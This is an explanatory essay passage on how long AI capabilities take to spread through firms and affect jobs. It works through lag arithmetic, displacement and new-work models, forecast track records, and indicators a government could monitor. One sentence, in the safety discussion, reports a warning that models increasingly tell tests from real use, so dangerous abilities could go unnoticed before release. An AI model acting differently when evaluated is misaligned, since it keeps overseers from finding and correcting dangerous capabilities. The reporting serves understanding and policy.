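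Some people do disagree about capability itself. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research was done. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow for jobs.

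### Adding up uncertain lags

Suppose a forecaster expects the median firm to cross 2 years after capability arrival, half of firms to adopt 5 years after that, and the effect on clerks' jobs to show in the statistics 3 years later still. The standard deviations, which measure the typical size of the error in each lag, are 1, 3 and 2 years. The expected total is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 years. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

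√(1² + 3² + 2²) = √14 = 3.7 years

If the total roughly follows a bell curve, there is an 80% chance that the effect will appear between 5 and 15 years after the capability.

Better data on prices and quality would mainly improve the estimate of the crossing date. Halving the uncertainty about that date, from 1 year to 0.5, lowers the standard deviation of the total only from 3.7 to 3.6 years. Halving the uncertainty about how long firms take to adopt lowers it to 2.7. A forecaster of effects should therefore spend more time studying how firms adopted similar tools than refining the price trend.

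But the lags may be correlated. A cautious industry may be slow to approve a tool, slow to buy it and slow to reorganise around it, and the errors then add up instead of partly cancelling out. Each pair of lags adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the sum of squares, where ρ is their correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the sum rises from 14 to 25 and the standard deviation of the total lag rises to 5 years.

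| Assumption | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| Unrelated lags | 3.7 years |
| Unrelated lags, crossing date known exactly | 3.6 years |
| Unrelated lags, uncertainty about adoption halved | 2.7 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 between all lags | 5.0 years |
| Correlation of 0.5, crossing date known exactly | 3.6 years |

Correlation between the lags makes the initial forecast less certain but early evidence more useful. If the median firm crosses a year later than expected, a forecaster who thinks the lags are unrelated moves the final date back by one year. A forecaster who thinks their correlation is 0.5 also adds 1.5 years to the adoption lag and a year to the last lag, so the final date moves back by 3.5 years.

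Lags can also be negatively correlated, for example if firms that adopt late buy a more mature product and benefit from it sooner. If only the last two lags are related, with a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation falls to 2.8 years.

A single national lag can leave out large differences in adoption. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people already use general-purpose AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, but at very different rates around the world. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Adoption also varies widely between industries, as the figures for American information firms and hotels showed.

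Estimating the lag separately for each sector is safer than using a single average. Suppose a tenth of workers are in sectors where effects take 4 years, the rest are in sectors where they take 12, and AI eventually reduces the labour needed for current output by 20% in every sector. The national reduction is 2% after 4 years and 20% after 12. A forecast based on the average lag of 11.2 years would miss the early losses, which all fall on the same tenth of workers.

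### Effects that need only one user

AI can change national productivity or employment only if many people use it for much of their work. If AI assists 6% of working hours and makes those hours 25% more productive, national output per hour rises by only 1.5%. Spread over three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

A single capable user can cause some other effects, so the relevant date for those is when the first user crosses the threshold, not when the median user does. In the invoice example, where gains have a spread of 1.5 and cost halves every year, the user with the largest gain in a thousand crosses 6.7 years before the median user. If cost falls by 20% a year, the gap is almost 21 years.

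Criminals may also have a much lower quality threshold than firms. The agent that wrote market reports had to succeed at least 16.5% of the time to be worth running, since someone had to check every attempt. Suppose an AI-written scam message costs one cent to produce and send, and brings in $500 when it works. Nobody has to check it, so the scam breaks even if one message in 50,000 succeeds.

Some risks from AI do not require widespread adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, although data on how often they do so are limited. They also cite AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that malicious and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

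Even when a dangerous capability arrives may be hard to establish for such risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The harm an attacker does also depends on how quickly others adopt defences. If AI helps one attacker find a flaw in common software, thousands of organisations must install the repair, and each stays exposed until it does.

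Automated AI research could also have large effects without mass adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which a laboratory uses its own models to design better ones and makes years of progress in months, before the models have much effect on the wider economy. People outside the laboratory might see little of this until it released a product. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts expect such a process to cause an explosion of capabilities. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year.

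How much automation would speed up research depends on the work that remains. If AI does a share a of the work k times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole becomes

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research goes 3.6 times faster. If it does half of the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a laboratory could also choose projects that rely more on what AI does quickly.

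The evidence on how much of this research AI can do is mixed. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their results are early, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

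### Will AI speed up its own adoption?

Kapoor and colleagues consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and so to determine how fast AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor first made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

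In an example from medicine, Kapoor and colleagues consider the prediction that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, to which critics reply that clinical trials take years. Suppose that finding a drug takes 3 years and testing it takes 7. If AI finds the drug in three months, the total falls only from 10 years to 7.25. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critics about the delay, but ask whether the trials could be faster, for example by simulating some tests on computers. If such changes cut testing to 4 years, the total would fall to 4.25.

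According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect rapid diffusion argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve many of the problems that delay its own deployment. Competition between companies and countries would add pressure to adopt. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

In the cost rule for agents, such a system would mainly reduce the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work. If the agent in the market report example could do the fitting itself for $20,000 instead of $200,000, the minimum volume would fall from about 1,000 reports a year to about 100, and firms would have much less reason to wait. But the agent could not grant itself a medical licence, accept legal liability, or shorten the time that side effects take to appear in a clinical trial.

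The measured effects of earlier AI tools support the expectation of slow change. Sarma and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. In another experiment, consultants using GPT-4 did better on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse on tasks outside them. Both experiments tested systems much weaker than current ones, so they provide little evidence about a system that could manage its own deployment.

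Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, measure the adoption of each technology from its first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2 in 2019 for generative AI. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached a similar level at about the same age, and the PC took sixteen years. By this measure, workers have adopted AI quickly, but not at an unprecedented rate.

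Neither side can settle the argument with adoption figures alone. It would be more informative to measure how long each new generation of AI takes to fit into the work of similar firms, and at what cost. If one generation took a year to fit in and the next took a month, that would support the idea that AI shortens its own deployment.

### Job losses before new jobs

The speed of adoption affects both when jobs disappear and how many disappear at once. In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms use a similar cost rule to decide which tasks to give to AI. Existing firms have customers and procedures, so they can save labour immediately. Cheaper production would also let them sell more, but finding the extra customers takes time.

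AI also makes it worthwhile to try developing new products. Founders do most of the early work themselves, unpaid, and hire more workers as the products near completion and find customers, so paid work tends to fall before it recovers.

Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50% improvement in AI's computing efficiency together with a 25% fall in the basic effort needed to start a project. They assumed that existing firms would close half the gap to their new sales level in about three and a half years.

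| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover | Paid hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, and firms can expand at once | 0.07% | About 4 years | +0.27% |
| All at once, and firms expand slowly | 4.6% | About 3 years | +0.32% |
| Over seven years, and firms expand slowly | 0.23% | Just under 7 years | +0.32% |

The largest loss is one-twentieth as large when the same improvement spreads over seven years, because new work has time to replace the old. When the improvement is sudden, real wages also fall by 9% at first. A forecast of slower adoption therefore implies a smaller disruption as well as a later one.

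The long-run result depends heavily on how people are assumed to respond to higher incomes. If they choose more leisure as they get richer, paid hours could still be about 0.5% lower after 15 years, even though consumption would be higher. The 50% improvement is also an invented number, and the losses could be much greater if AI improved more. The model is therefore more useful for predicting the order of events than their size.

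American data from the computing era give some support to that order. By 1982, industries more exposed to automation had lost more jobs at existing firms, and new firms had done little extra hiring. By 1998, new firms seemed to offset more of the losses, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate.

American payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden fall in employment. Industries whose workers are more exposed to language models did not lose significantly more jobs at existing workplaces than less exposed industries. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that these findings are consistent both with their gradual scenario and with AI having no effect on payrolls.

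Effects may appear earlier among some groups of workers. Esposito and Zhang cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Other studies found 10–20% more new firms in industries where AI can help founders most. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption.

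Official statistics could also exaggerate the losses. They promptly record jobs that disappear from payrolls, but miss much of the work that founders and contractors do until it becomes a regular job. If the new work took one to three years on average to reach the payroll figures, a government that relied on them would see the 0.23% fall in the gradual scenario as a fall of 0.6–1.0%, about three or four times the actual loss.

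### Forecasts of adoption and how they have scored

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys in which experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and members of the public make forecasts about AI. One question is about the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist, so it measures intensity of use and not just adoption. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* lists median expert forecasts of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%.

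Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the actual share in 2025 at 5.7%, so the experts' forecast was about 30% too low. The share now has to grow by only 18% a year to reach the forecast 8% in 2027, and by 26% a year to reach 18% in 2030. It had been growing faster than that since November 2024, when it was about 4.1%, so both forecasts may also prove too low.

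Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also checked his own and others' forecasts of capabilities, revenue and economic effects.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
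| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4% in 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effects by now (most forecasters) | No large effects |

The forecasters greatly underestimated AI's capabilities, somewhat underestimated its use, and were right about its effect on the economy. Long lags between these three stages would produce this pattern. But it is easy to be right that nothing large will happen within eighteen months, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. A correct forecast of small effects in 2026 is also weak evidence about effects in 2035.

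The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Bold forecasts did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failed predictions included AI replacing radiologists and AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to support a general conclusion. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas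 Todd thinks AI company leaders did fairly well if one allows six to eighteen months for what they expected in six.

Expertise doesn't necessarily make short-term forecasts more accurate. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts and superforecasters can still disagree widely about longer-term adoption. The median expert in the newer panel expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

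The panel's forecast of AGI is closer than most to a forecast of when AI will cross a price and quality threshold, because its definition of AGI includes a price. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree such a system existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

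Employers would not switch to a system that cost five times as much as a worker, so a system would meet the definition shortly before it reached the cost threshold. If the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the system would cost the same as a worker in less than eight months. But the definition leaves out the costs of checking the system's work and fitting it into the firm, so many firms would reach the threshold much later.

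The question is also about what the panel will believe, which may differ from what AI can do. Similar wording caused a reporting error on another question in the panel, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted that the institute had revised its report.

Forecasts can become outdated while people are still making them. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time they take a person, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR, the research organisation that runs the test, reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

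### What a government could track

Because the stages are far apart, a government needs evidence on each one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that it agree in advance on which observations would trigger a review of its plans. The table combines two of their triggers with measures based on the cost rule and on Esposito and Zhang's model.

| What to follow | Indicator | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Longest project that AI can complete alone | Software projects lasting several weeks would count against slow forecasts |
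| AI research | Share of research work that AI automates | A share above 50% would do the same |
| Crossing | Cost per accepted result, and time needed to fit AI into a firm's work, by sector | Shows whether AI is shortening its own deployment |
| Intensity of use | Share of working hours that AI assists | Changes even when the number of users does not |
| Jobs | Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations | May fall before total employment does |
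| New work | New businesses, first hires and contractors' hours | Payroll statistics record these late |

Esposito and Zhang propose combining the last two kinds of evidence in a ratio of paid hours in new activities to paid hours that AI has displaced. A ratio above one would mean that new work more than replaces the old. But the ratio requires an estimate of how many hours people would have worked without AI, and the choice of estimate can determine the result. A similar ratio they calculated for American jobs from 1990 to 2018 was 1.09 with one measure of job losses and 2.92 with another.

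Tax and business records could show some of the missing work. In 2024 the number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the figures do not show whether AI contributed to the rise.

The right moment to act depends on the effect. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, and adjusting labour policy as effects appear in the job market. Statistics arrive late, so a labour ministry would need quarterly surveys of hours and hiring, as well as payroll data, to follow the second recommendation. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for proof can leave people unprotected.

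The hardest indicator to obtain is the share of AI research that AI does, because the laboratories hold the data. Researchers' own accounts are a poor substitute, since researchers may misjudge their speed as the programmers did. A laboratory may also be reluctant to publish its figures while its competitors keep theirs private. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that laboratories agree on common measures, either voluntarily or through an arrangement with the government to share them.
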